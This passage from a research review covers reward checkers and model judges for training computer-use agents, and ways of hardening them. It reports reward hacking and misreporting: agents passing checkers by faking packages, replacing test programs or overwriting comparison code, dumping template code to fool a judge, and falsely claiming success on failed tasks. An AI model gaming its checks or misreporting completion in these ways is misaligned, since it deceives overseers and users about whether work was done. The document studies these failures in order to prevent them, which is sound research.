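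Kang and colleagues did not measure how many shortcuts the near misses prevent. Their ablations, which remove one component at a time, change the training examples but not the checker test.

### Hiding the solution script from the checker's author

*CUA-Gym* addresses a different source of bad checkers. When one model both builds the solved state and writes the checker, the checker tends to follow the steps the model took to build that state instead of testing what the user asked for. *CUA-Gym* therefore gives the two jobs to separate agents.

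The process begins with an instruction and a longer description of the starting state and the expected result. A coordinating agent launches two virtual machines. An agent called the Generator writes one script that sets up the starting state on the first machine and another that creates the solved state on the second. A separate agent, the Discriminator, writes the checker. It can read the instruction, the description, notes on the application and the state of both machines, but not the Generator's scripts or working folder.

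The coordinator accepts the result if both scripts run, the checker gives 0 to the starting state and 1 to the solved state, and a scan of the checker's code finds no forbidden pattern. Otherwise the Discriminator writes a report and the agents try again, for up to five rounds.

In one task, the agent has to save an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario in a workbook, each with its own five values. The Generator mistakenly gave both scenarios the pessimistic values. A checker copied from the Generator's script might have repeated the mistake, but the Discriminator had written its checker from the task description. The supposedly solved state therefore scored only 0.65, and the Generator corrected the values in the next round.

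Separating the agents does not prevent every checker error. Both can miss a mistake in the description of the expected result because they read the same one. The Discriminator can also inspect the solved state, so it could still write a checker that accepts only that version. Unlike SCOPE-Gen, this loop includes no near misses. It would accept a timesheet checker that tested the formula but ignored the number format, since that checker would give 0 to the untouched file and 1 to the solved one.

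The code scan rejects six types of reward:

- setting a "verified" flag to true without computing anything;
- giving a flag a constant value and then adding points for it;
- returning a fixed score of 0.5 or 1 without inspecting the environment;
- giving points just because a file exists, as mentioned earlier;
- running external programs, whose results are hard to reproduce and easy to fake;
- adding points after a comment that says a check took place, when no code performs it.

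A scan like this catches careless code more reliably than bad logic. For example, *CUA-Gym* publishes part of a checker for sorting six files into folders. It gives points for each file that is in the right folder and no longer on the desktop. As printed, it doesn't check the files' contents, so an agent could delete the originals, create six empty files with the same names and earn full reward. This loophole is probably harmless in training because moving the files is easier than faking them. The padding checker is more worrying because typing "A2" is easier than writing a formula.

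Tasks that survive the loop go through two filters. First, several language models from different developers review each task for problems such as ambiguous instructions and exploitable checkers. A task needs majority approval to continue, and this stage removed about 3,100 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempts each remaining task several times. This removed another 1,278, mostly because the model never solved them or solved them too easily. Together, the filters removed about 12% of the tasks that reached them, leaving 32,112.

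The trial rollouts also test the checker. A separate model judges each rollout from its final screenshot and a list of success criteria, and *CUA-Gym* compares the judge's average score with the checker's. If the two differ by more than a set amount, the task goes back to the Discriminator to repair the checker, and *CUA-Gym* drops the task if two repairs don't help. This can expose both false passes and false fails, but opposite errors can cancel out in the averages, as they can in unconfirmed gain. Comparing the existing verdicts rollout by rollout would catch these errors.

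### What the CUA-Gym results show about the separation

The researchers trained two open models on these tasks and tested them on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of OSWorld. The smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, improved from 54.5% to 62.1%, and the larger, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, from 62.2% to 72.6%. On WebArena, whose sites did not appear in training, the gains were 3.7 and 2.0 points.

Before reinforcement learning, both models were trained to imitate successful rollouts by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The smaller model was at about 53% after that stage, so its improvement seems to come from the reinforcement learning. The largest runs used a single random seed each, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

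These gains are evidence that the checkers reward useful behavior. The test tasks have their own checkers, so an agent that had learned only to exploit loopholes in *CUA-Gym*'s checkers would not have improved much. But the scores don't show how often the agent took shortcuts in training, or whether separating the two agents reduced those shortcuts.

The researchers report no ablation that isolates the effect of the separation. They say that checkers written with access to the Generator's scripts showed the forbidden patterns in early prototypes, but they give no counts and did not train an agent on those checkers. They also report that training reward and OSWorld-Verified scores rose together in runs on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks. This is evidence against severe reward hacking, but every run used the separation, so the runs might have gone equally well without it. A direct test would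 be to train the same model separately on two sets of checkers, one written with access to the scripts and one without, and audit both runs with the same second grader.

### Attacking the checker before training

Near misses and trial rollouts cover mistakes that an agent might make while trying to do the task. Reinforcement learning also reinforces odder behavior if it earns reward, and people have usually found these loopholes one at a time. This can be slow, as OSWorld shows. Its developers released OSWorld-Verified in July 2025, fifteen months after the original paper, and seventeen people signed the announcement. *CUA-Gym*, which has 87 times as many tasks as OSWorld, estimates that an expert needs hours to build one task with its environment and checker by hand. Its own pipeline costs about $0.43 per task for models and machines.

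Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automate the search for loopholes. They first asked three frontier models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without doing them or seeing the checkers' code. The models passed 323 tasks this way, or 16%. The group's later paper reports 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%, for what appears to be the same set of 3,632 successful attacks, so the share is approximate. In an April 2026 audit, a Berkeley team reported attacks with almost 100% success across eight agent benchmarks.

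A checker with one loophole often has others. In a task from the audit, the agent has to configure a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Models passed by installing fake packages, by starting a fake process, and by replacing the program that reports the resolutions with a script that prints the expected answer. Fixing any one of these loopholes would have left the other two.

The loop alternates between attacking the checker and repairing it. A model called the hacker tries to pass the checker without doing the task. When it succeeds, a fixer changes the checker to reject that exploit. A solver then attempts the task without exploits, and the loop keeps the change only if the solver passes. The hacker then attacks the new version, and the cycle repeats until the hacker runs out of exploits or the loop reaches its limit. The hacker can read the checker's code, which helps a weaker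 model find loopholes that a stronger one might discover without seeing the code. Fixers can also share repairs between tasks that use the same grading code.

Zhong and colleagues tested this first on KernelBench, which asks for faster versions of GPU programs. Gemini 3 Flash served as both hacker and fixer, and stronger models then attacked the repaired checkers. Before the repairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 76% of its attacks without hints and in 62% when told to use a published exploit, while Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 61% without hints. After the repairs, all three rates fell to zero.

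The final checker also rejected every honest solution. To save computation, the researchers had used a stored reference solution in place of the solver. That stored solution never called the standard function for loading custom GPU code, so it kept passing after the fixer blocked the function. The researchers later had the fixer relax two of the defenses. Gemini's honest attempts then passed 98% of the time and Opus's passed 92%, about the same as before hardening, and the attacks still failed.

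The second test covered 77 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench and used a model as the solver. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 39% to 17% without hints and from 50% to 39% with published exploits. Its honest pass rate fell from 76.1% to 65.2%, so the repairs eliminated about one in seven honest successes. In a task about debugging a statistical model, for example, the fixer compared the agent's calculations with a reference. This stopped the agent from faking convergence, but it also rejected valid solutions that added a standard penalty term to the objective.

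A checker that sees only the final state cannot verify some requirements. For example, one task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the test container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

### Isolated grading and stronger validation

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, made two main changes to the loop. They moved grading to a separate machine and copied over only the files the agent was supposed to produce, so the agent could no longer tamper with the checker or the software it relies on. They also made each repair pass three tests. A reviewer had to confirm that the repair hadn't changed what the task requires, stored honest solutions still had to pass, and a model had to solve the task again without help.

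GPT-5.6 Luna hardened 102 Terminal Bench tasks, and three stronger models then made three attempts of each kind on every task. The table shows success rates in percent with the original checkers, after isolation alone, and after the full loop.

| Model | Attacks without the checker's code | Attacks with the code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5 → 19.9 → 7.8 | 82.4 → 89.9 → 49.3 | 90.5 → 91.2 → 92.5 |
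| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9 → 30.1 → 12.1 | 99.3 → 96.1 → 63.1 | 93.1 → 94.4 → 91.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 → 19.9 → 8.2 | 83.3 → 78.4 → 40.2 | 80.7 → 81.4 → 79.1 |

The attack rates warrant some caution because GPT-5.6 Sol also judged which passes were hacks, including its own. Still, the main result is encouraging, since attacks made without access to the checker's code became much rarer and honest success changed by about two points at most. Those attacks are closer to training conditions, where an agent normally can't read its checker. But an agent in training hasn't been told to cheat, so even these rates don't estimate how often it would take shortcuts.

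Isolation cut Opus 5's success rate with published exploits from 95.4% to 18.3%, and the loop lowered it further to 5.2%. Without isolation, the rate was still 82.0% at the end of the loop.

Repeated attacks also found loopholes that a single repair missed. In a task to fix a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, the hacker first replaced the tests. After the fixer protected them, the hacker disabled a NumPy function that the tests used to compare results. The fixer then wrote its own comparison function, and the hacker overwrote it. In later attacks, the hacker made up answers to the test cases or ended the tests early. Opus 5 beat a checker that had been repaired in one pass in all three attempts, but it did not beat the final version in any attempt.

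The three tests of each repair protected honest work but let more attacks succeed. Without these tests, Opus 5's honest success rate ended at 71.2% instead of 91.2%, while its attacks with the code succeeded 57.5% of the time instead of 63.1%. A low attack rate is of little use if the checker also rejects honest work.

It is less clear which of the three tests mattered. Removing the stored solutions lowered honest success to 87.6%, and removing either of the others left it about the same or slightly higher. With 306 attempts per version, differences of a few points could be noise. In at least one case, only the fresh attempt exposed a faulty repair, which had passed all 11 stored solutions but left out a file that a new honest solution needed.

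Results were less favorable on 155 tasks from SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks. After hardening, attacks without the code still succeeded between 20.2% and 35.1% of the time, depending on the model. Honest success fell by 3.9 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.0 for Opus 5 and 8.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Large-scale training also uses automatically generated tasks, so these figures may be a better guide to it than those from Terminal Bench.

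### Using the loop for GUI agents

Neither hacker-fixer paper used a GUI environment or trained an agent on the hardened checkers. Zeng and colleagues leave the effect on reinforcement learning to future work. The attack results therefore show that the loop closes loopholes in command-line and GPU tasks, but they don't show whether a GUI agent trained on repaired checkers would take fewer shortcuts.

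The method should transfer most easily to tasks whose result is a file, such as a spreadsheet or a presentation, because a separate machine can grade a copy. Grading is harder to isolate when a task changes system settings or the state of a running application, because the checker may need to inspect the computer the agent used, including any program the agent could have replaced.

Each of *CUA-Gym*'s 94 imitation websites has an interface through which setup scripts write the site's data and checkers read it back. The interface is at the same web address as the site, and the session's identifier appears in the browser's address bar, so an agent with a terminal could in principle write the finished state directly without using the site. *CUA-Gym* reports no case of this, but a hacker model would probably try it early. All 94 sites share the same interface design, so one repair, such as requiring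 a password that only the setup scripts have, could protect them all.

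## Judges that read screenshots or inspect the computer

A checker needs a result that a program can read, and many tasks don't leave one. If a user asks an agent to compare delivery times on two live shopping sites, there is no file to inspect and the developer can't query either shop's database. Writing a checker for every task is also slow. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, wrote 7,560 tasks for Windows, macOS and Linux and used a model judge instead. The judge read the instruction and the final screenshot, then labeled the task complete or incomplete.

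### Why false passes do more damage

Sumyk and Kosovan argue that a judge's false passes reinforce the wrong behavior, while its false fails mainly make rewards rarer and slow learning. *ZeroGUI* (2025), which trained GUI agents on a model judge's verdicts, also found that false passes affected training more. False fails still matter, because a judge as strict as OS-Themis can leave an agent with little to learn from.

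Sumyk and Kosovan tried to correct for both errors. They estimated the judge's false-pass rate *a* and false-fail rate *b*, and replaced its verdict r, which is 0 or 1, with

corrected reward = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

If the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates are both 10%, the corrected reward is 1.125 for a pass and −0.125 for a fail. Real successes then earn 1 on average, and real failures earn 0. But a shortcut that always fools the judge earns 1.125, more than the average real success, so the correction still leaves an incentive to fool the judge.

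Sumyk and Kosovan trained a separate agent for each operating system. Success on OSWorld was 28.3% before training, 41.8% with the judge's raw verdicts and 43.2% with the correction. The correction added more on macOS (5.4 points) and Windows (8.5 points). These gains are hard to explain, because within one operating system the correction only shifts and stretches the reward. GRPO would cancel the correction by recentering and rescaling each group's rewards. Sumyk and Kosovan used PPO, in which the scale of the reward can affect the size of the updates. The gains may come from this effect or from variation between runs. They also acknowledge that the judge's error rates may change as the agent improves.

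### Judges that trust the agent's account

*OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of judges on four platforms, found that their most common error was marking incomplete tasks as complete. The judges relied more on the agent's text history than on the screen, and on the hardest cases most did little better than chance. An agent trained against such a judge could get a higher reward by describing its work better.

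One approach is to hide the agent's responses from the judge, as *ZeroGUI* does. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge on the instruction and a video made of one screenshot per step, without the agent's reasoning or actions. The judge was right on 84.7% of 789 held-out examples. Its precision and recall imply that it marked about 18% of the failed attempts as successes.

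The researchers created many of the failures in the judge's training data by pairing successful recordings with a different instruction. These examples may not train the judge well to catch shortcuts, because an agent taking a shortcut is usually working on the right task and leaves a screen that looks relevant. Hiding the agent's text from the judge also fails when the user asked a question, because that text is the result.

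### The Universal Verifier

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a judge developed mostly at Microsoft that compares the agent's text with the screen. It scores web tasks in several stages.

It starts by writing a rubric, or list of criteria with points, from the task alone. In early versions, one model call both wrote and scored the rubric, and the criteria drifted toward whatever the agent had done. Early rubrics also included requirements that weren't in the task. For a task to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify, the old rubric included ticket prices and links, so a good rollout scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Under the new rubric, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

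Each criterion is scored separately, so an agent doesn't lose points twice for the same mistake. In one task, an agent had to find the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest last name. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for then reporting Timberlake's net worth.

Next, a model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and the verifier keeps the few most relevant screenshots for each criterion. The older judge from WebVoyager, a web benchmark, instead reads up to 30 screenshots at once. Selecting screenshots per criterion avoids the crowding that made CUAJudge more lenient, and the verifier can still find a decisive message from the middle of a long rollout.

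The verifier then scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's actions and text and then with the selected screenshots. The first pass leaves out the screenshots because a model that has them from the start may use them to fill gaps in the agent's account. Differences between the two scores point to claims that need a closer look, and the screenshots take precedence. In one rollout, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, although the abstract the agent had opened gave 2.8%.

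The verifier produces a process score and an outcome. The process score is the share of applicable rubric points that the agent earned. The outcome is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If an agent finds the right product, hits a login wall and reports the problem, it can earn full process credit but still fails on outcome. A separate pass looks for side effects.

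This separation is useful for diagnosis, but training on the process score may create a new shortcut, where the agent stops at the first plausible obstacle. The rubric deducts points for giving up after one failed attempt, but the agent could still learn which obstacles the judge accepts as reasons to stop.

### How well the verifier agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues compared three judges' verdicts with human labels on rollouts by Fara-7B, a small web agent. In-house experts labeled 140 rollouts, and annotators from the company Browserbase labeled another 106. WebJudge is an earlier judge that selects screenshots by their relevance to the whole task. The table gives false passes as a percentage of the rollouts people labeled failures, and false fails as a percentage of those they labeled successes.

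| Judge | Model | In-house: false passes | In-house: false fails | Browserbase: false passes | Browserbase: false fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45 | 24 | 60 | 12 |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10 | 44 | 28 | 18 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22 | 33 | 40 | 12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7 | 57 | 26 | 29 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1 | 32 | 8 | 31 |

The Universal Verifier's false-pass rate is 1% to 8%, compared with at least 45% for WebVoyager's judge and at least 22% for WebJudge. Part of that difference comes from the newer model. On the in-house rollouts, switching the older judges to GPT-5.2 removed most of their false passes, but they then rejected 44% and 57% of the real successes. The Universal Verifier rejected 32%, so its design also seems to help.

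The 1% figure is probably optimistic. The verifier's designers used the in-house rollouts to develop it over 32 experiments, and the published rates imply that only about 59 of the 140 rollouts were failures.

The problem with the Browserbase figures is that the table uses labels annotators could change after reading the verifier's reasoning. Against their original labels, made without seeing its verdict, the verifier's false-pass rate was 5% but its false-fail rate was 62%. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. On the original labels, raw agreement supports this, at 79% between the verifier and the annotators and 80% between annotators. But Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.39 between the verifier and the annotators, compared with 0.57 between annotators.

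The annotators changed 34 outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure. Some of these changes clearly corrected mistakes. For example, in a search for the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions, the verifier identified a cheaper listing that the agent had missed. In other cases, the annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation. The false-pass rate was low against both the original and the revised labels, which is the more important result for reinforcement learning.

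Even an 8% false positive rate could be too high on hard tasks. If an agent succeeds in 5% of its rollouts, a judge with the verifier's Browserbase error rates would pass about 35 real successes and 76 failures in every 1,000 rollouts. That would be tolerable if the 76 failures had little in common, but if many involved the same behavior, the agent would learn it.

Rosset and colleagues present the verifier as a possible source of rewards, but they report no training run that used it. One obstacle would be the number of model calls. A rollout with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 calls. Each SeekJudge run had 4,800 rollouts, which would take about 312,000 calls at that rate.

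### Judges that operate the computer

Some evidence, such as a setting in a menu the agent didn't open, never appears in a screenshot. A judge can look for it by using the computer after the agent finishes. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that the read-only inspections in *Agentic Reward Modeling* raised accuracy on OSWorld-Verified from 84.7% to 92.9%.

An inspecting judge has to decide what to check and when to stop, and Wang and colleagues trained VeriCUA to make both decisions. It has a small Judge model, with 4 billion parameters in the main version, and a separate Probe model that operates the computer. The Judge reads the task, the agent's actions and its latest screenshots, then writes three to five checks and marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved. If all are satisfied, the rollout passes, and if any is violated, it fails. Otherwise, the Probe investigates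 the unresolved checks for up to 15 steps and returns what it found. The Judge can request up to two such rounds.

The choice of check can determine whether the Probe finds anything. One task was to disable a presentation program's Presenter Console. A baseline judge's check specified only that the console should be off, and the Probe searched for nine steps without finding the setting. VeriCUA's check also named the menu path (Tools > Options), and the Probe found the setting in two steps. In another task, every slide needed speaker notes. GPT-5.4's check was a slide-by-slide comparison that never reached a verdict, while VeriCUA's check was a search for one slide without notes, which stopped once it found one.

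Wang and colleagues couldn't train the Judge with ordinary GRPO, which needs several attempts from the same starting point. The Judge starts from whatever state the agent left, and replaying the agent's actions may not recreate that state. Two states with matching screenshots can still differ, for example in unsaved edits, and the inspection itself can change the state. The Judge therefore gets one verification attempt per final state, and the training algorithm compares its reward with the average over a batch of different final states.

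The reward for a correct verdict is 1.0 without an inspection and 0.7 with one. A wrong verdict costs 0.7 without an inspection and 0.3 with one, and an unresolved verdict costs 1.0. Suppose the Judge would be right with probability q from the screenshots and with probability r after inspecting. Inspecting has the higher expected reward when

r > 1.7q − 0.4

If an inspection would always reveal the truth, it raises the Judge's expected reward only when q is below about 82%. A Judge that is 90% sure a task succeeded therefore gets a higher expected reward by passing it without inspecting. Skipping the inspection saves computation, but it gives an agent a reason to leave a convincing final screen. The Judge's reward is also the same for false passes and false fails, although false passes do more harm in training.

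### Better agreement and better agents

VeriCUA agreed with the benchmarks' checkers 74.1% of the time, averaged over three benchmarks, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.4 in the same two-part system with a few examples in its prompt. It also used about half as many Probe tokens. The average hides large differences:

| Benchmark | Rollouts | GPT-5.4 with examples | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 414 | 81.4% | 82.0% |
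| MobileWorld (phone) | 100 | 66.3% | 77.5% |
| WebArena-Verified (web) | 100 | 58.5% | 62.8% |

VeriCUA trained only on OSWorld, so its results on the other two benchmarks are encouraging. But it was barely ahead on OSWorld itself, and most of the average gain comes from 100 phone rollouts.

Wang and colleagues then used VeriCUA's verdicts to train a 4-billion-parameter agent on 206 OSWorld tasks, each involving one application. Pass@4, the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in four attempts, rose from 43.93% to 47.14% overall. On 74 tasks that required several applications and were not used in training, it rose from 17.57% to 22.97%.

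Both gains are relative to the agent before reinforcement learning. A comparison with the same system using an untrained Judge is a better test of VeriCUA's training. The agent trained with VeriCUA completed 132 of 280 tasks, compared with 128 (45.71%) for the agent trained with the untrained Judge, 127 with *ZeroGUI*'s judge and 123 before training. On the multi-application tasks, the agent trained with the untrained Judge reached 20.27%, and the one trained with VeriCUA completed two more tasks. These differences are small enough to be noise, and Pass@4 can rise even if the agent's average success rate doesn't.

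The results also do not show fewer shortcuts. During the agent's training, VeriCUA agreed with the checkers on 81.4% of rollouts, compared with 77.8% for the untrained Judge, and its false-fail rate was 4.6% instead of 10.0%. Wang and colleagues give no false-pass rate, but the other figures imply a rough minimum. Of the 18.6% of rollouts on which VeriCUA disagreed with the checkers, false fails can account for at most 4.6 points and unresolved verdicts for 0.4, so at least about 13% of all rollouts were probably false passes. The same subtraction gives at least 10% for the untrained Judge. VeriCUA's higher agreement could therefore come entirely from recognizing more genuine successes.

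Some of these apparent false passes may be checker errors or ordinary mistakes rather than shortcuts. The Judge also tried to inspect the computer in only about 4% of cases during this run, so the experiment mostly tested its reading of screenshots.

### Predicting which mistakes an agent will exploit

Agreement is an average over the rollouts in the test set, while reinforcement learning can concentrate on one kind of mistake. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, using judges that compared a small language model's answers to math problems with a reference. Some judges accepted junk such as a lone "{". The model rarely produced junk by itself, so the researchers added 14 junk patterns to its earlier training at different rates.

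They predicted that the model would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure, which is

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses with the pattern × share of those the judge passes

This was right in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs. It exploited the model that judge was built from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one run. The more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the less accurate one.

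The model never exploited a judge on easy problems, where frequent honest successes shrink the advantage of a false pass.

These were short text answers with planted patterns, so the exact thresholds won't carry over to GUI agents, but the calculation should still be useful. Suppose an agent forgets to save in 10% of its rollouts and the judge passes 60% of those. With 64 rollouts per step, almost four unsaved documents would earn reward at each step, on average. A developer could estimate both rates from the agent's own rollouts before training. The estimate would need updating, since exposure predicts only the first exploit, not any that may replace it.

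Another option is to retrain the judge during the run. According to Hu and colleagues, the WebRL system trains its reward model on rollouts from the current agent, so that the judge keeps up as the agent's behavior changes. They still consider robustness under sustained training an open problem.

### The code that fooled Gaia2's judge

In *Gaia2*, an agent learned to use code to exploit an unintended loophole. The agent used tool calls in simulated phone apps such as email, contacts and a calendar, rather than operating a screen. The verifier compared each action that changed something with a reference solution, using exact checks for details such as an email's ID and a model judge for free text.

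The exploit appeared in search tasks, where the only such action is a final message with the answer. In the published example, the agent had to find which contact the user had the most calendar events with. Its message began like a normal answer but turned into long template code with nested conditions and counters. The judge passed the message even though it never named anyone.

The style check that stopped this was a second model check, the same for every task. The researchers saw no further reward hacking in follow-up experiments, but they published no rates before or after adding the check, so the size of the effect is unknown. The check probably worked because a model doesn't have to understand code to recognize that a message to a user shouldn't look like code. It would be less likely to catch a fluent message with a wrong answer.

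On ordinary rollouts, the verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 trajectories, and 99% of its passes were correct, compared with 53% for a model judge given all the criteria at once. But those trajectories came from running various models on the benchmark, not from an agent trained against the verifier, so they might contain few exploits like this one.

A GUI agent could attempt something similar by putting text on the screen. If a judge reads only the final screenshot, an agent might learn to open a text editor and type that the task is complete. A style check on the agent's closing message would miss this, because the misleading text would be in the screenshot. Developers could test a judge for this weakness before training by adding such text to screenshots of failed rollouts and counting how many verdicts change.

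## Rewarding an agent for saying a task cannot be done

Some tasks are impossible, for example because the application lacks the feature, the file does not exist, or the item is sold out. If the grader rewards only completion, the agent can earn reward on such a task only by appearing to complete it. The agent might order a similar item and pass a checker that tests only whether an order exists, or it might claim success to a judge that does not verify the claim.

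An infeasibility action ends the rollout and declares that the task can't be done, which gives the agent an honest way to earn the reward when the task is impossible. It differs from refusing a harmful request, which the agent could carry out, and from asking the user a question, which keeps the task open. In OSWorld, the FAIL action earns 1 on an impossible task, where nothing else earns credit, and 0 on a possible one, the same as an unsuccessful attempt. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scheme for 181 Windows tasks, 12 of which are impossible for reasons such as a missing file or an account the agent can't log in to.

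Agents that have a fail action don't necessarily use it. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran a system built on Qwen3.7-plus on 361 OSWorld tasks. The model that operated the computer never used its fail action in about 9,100 calls, and 64 of the system's 71 failures ended with a claim of success. In one of those 64, the model wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, but then declared it done.

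### When declaring pays

Suppose a completed task or a correct declaration earns 1, a failed attempt earns 0, and a wrong declaration costs c. Let b be the agent's belief that the task is impossible, and q its chance of success if the task is possible. The expected rewards are

declaring: b − (1 − b)c
attempting: (1 − b)q

Declaring therefore pays when

b > (c + q) / (1 + c + q)

The table shows this threshold for three levels of ability.

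| Chance of success if possible (q) | No penalty (c = 0) | Penalty of 1 (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 30% | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.64 |

Without a penalty for giving up wrongly, an agent with a 30% chance of completing a possible task should give up once it sees a 23% chance that the task is impossible, even though giving up at that point would be wrong about three times in four. Weaker agents should give up even sooner. About 8% of OSWorld's tasks are impossible, so an agent that always chose FAIL would score about 8%, two-thirds of the best model's score in the original experiments. An agent that can complete only 5% of the possible tasks, and can't tell which tasks are impossible, would score higher by always giving up than by trying.

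A penalty fixes this incentive, but under GRPO it can also reinforce failed attempts. If four of eight rollouts on a hard but possible task declare it impossible and the other four try and fail, then with no penalty (c = 0) every rollout scores 0 and the agent learns nothing. With c = 1, the average score is −0.5, so each declaration gets an advantage of −0.5 and each failed attempt gets +0.5 (before dividing by σ). The update then reinforces whatever the failed attempts did, including any false claims of success.

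The formula also assumes that the grader never passes an attempt at an impossible task. If it wrongly passes a share f of them, the threshold becomes

(c + q) / (1 − f + c + q)

With q at 0.3, c at 1 and f at 0.5, this raises the threshold from 0.57 to 0.72. OSWorld's rule prevents the problem on tasks labeled impossible, since only FAIL earns credit there. A judge that isn't given the label doesn't prevent it, and adding an infeasibility action won't help much if faking a result is easier.

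### Which tasks count as impossible

Whether a task is impossible often depends on which workarounds the user would accept. Suppose a user wants 200 photos renamed by date, and the photo application can't do this but a short script could. If the agent may use a terminal and the user cares only about the file names, the task is possible, and declaring it impossible is giving up. If the user has ruled out scripts, or the agent can only click, the declaration is correct.

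A developer who labels tasks by looking at the application's menus would therefore penalize agents for finding a legitimate workaround. *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?* (2026) shows that rejecting valid routes can make training less effective. An agent trained with a reward for reaching the goal completed 51.6% of test tasks, compared with 41.1% for one trained with a reward that accepted only a single reference route, and 38.7% before training. In one group, seven rollouts deleted an alarm in three actions each. One used a long press, the reference route, and six used the edit screen. The single-route reward gave those six a negative advantage. An "impossible" label is even more restrictive, because it rejects every route.

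Whether a shopping task can be done depends on the shop's stock and on what the instruction asks for. A stored label that marks a task on a live site as impossible becomes wrong when the shop restocks the item. If one brand of AA batteries is sold out, a user who asked for AA batteries would probably accept another, but a user who asked for a particular novel wouldn't accept a different one.

If one of three requested items is sold out, the most useful response is probably to buy the other two and report the problem, but neither DONE nor FAIL describes that outcome well. Wan and colleagues' SeekJudge instead scores impossibility from 0 to 100, with a proportional score if only some parts of a task target something that doesn't exist. Under its instructions, an agent's mistakes don't make a task more impossible, and the top score requires proof that the feature or data is absent. Without these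 rules, an agent could earn credit by searching badly and reporting that it found nothing.

Deciding whether to reward an agent for stopping is even harder when the instruction is contradictory. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju et al., 2026) introduces ConflictGUI, a benchmark that includes requests such as clicking the back arrow to reply to an email. The correct response in the benchmark is to terminate, but many users would rather the agent ignored the slip and clicked "reply". Terminating makes more sense when the agent would have to guess, for example if the user asks for the red button and all the buttons are blue. A reviewer checked 100 examples of each of the two types of conflict and approved 95% of one and 98% of the other. This suggests that the labels follow the benchmark's rule consistently, but users may still disagree with the rule.

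### Making tasks impossible by removing tools

One way to get clearer labels is to take a task agents can do and remove something they need for it. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) automated this for agents that call tools rather than operate a screen. They ran three models on each task, found the tools that appeared in every successful run, and removed them. This produced 1,036 impossible tasks from four existing datasets.

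People checked 283 of these tasks and confirmed that about 94% were impossible. Some of the rest may have had a workaround that none of the three models used. Training on such tasks would penalize an agent for succeeding and reward it for giving up. A GUI version could have the same problem, since removing a menu item might leave a keyboard shortcut that does the same thing.

Cheng and colleagues then asked nine models to judge whether each task was possible before starting. GPT-5.5 stopped on 76.5% of the impossible tasks, averaged over the four datasets, while Qwen3.5-9B stopped on only 26.1%. GPT-5.5 did somewhat worse on the original, possible tasks, completing 51.1% compared with Qwen3.5-9B's 57.9%. We can't tell from these success rates how often either model wrongly stopped, because wrongly declaring a task impossible and trying but failing both count as failures.

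Splitting the work between a planner and an executor reduced the average share of impossible tasks that models kept attempting from 54.6% to 17.5%. Part of that drop could come from planners being quicker to stop on any task, possible or not, since a model that stopped on every task would reduce the share to zero.

### Checking feasibility before acting

Kumar and colleagues' results are stronger evidence that a separate check can help, because they cover both kinds of error. Before their system changes anything, a feasibility check looks for evidence with read-only tools such as file reads, window inspection and web search. It correctly refused 20 of 27 impossible OSWorld tasks and wrongly refused none of the 334 possible ones. The system fully solved 80.3% of the 361 tasks. It presumably failed the other seven impossible tasks, since the model that took over after the check never used its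 fail action.

Huang and colleagues instead changed how the acting model itself behaves. Their method, ConflictGuard, prompts the agent to check the instruction against the screen. It also monitors the model's internal activations for patterns associated with conflicts and, when it detects one, shifts the activations in a direction associated with terminating. The table shows success rates, in percent, before and after applying ConflictGuard. For the two types of conflict, success means terminating correctly.

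| Model | Possible tasks | Contradictory instructions | Instructions that don't fit the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 74.6 → 71.4 | 0.9 → 44.2 | 2.0 → 66.6 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.6 → 76.8 | 5.2 → 46.0 | 5.0 → 42.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75.0 → 70.4 | 9.9 → 41.0 | 6.6 → 50.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.2 → 70.8 | 9.6 → 69.0 | 13.2 → 71.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4 → 76.4 | 9.4 → 84.2 | 7.4 → 71.4 |

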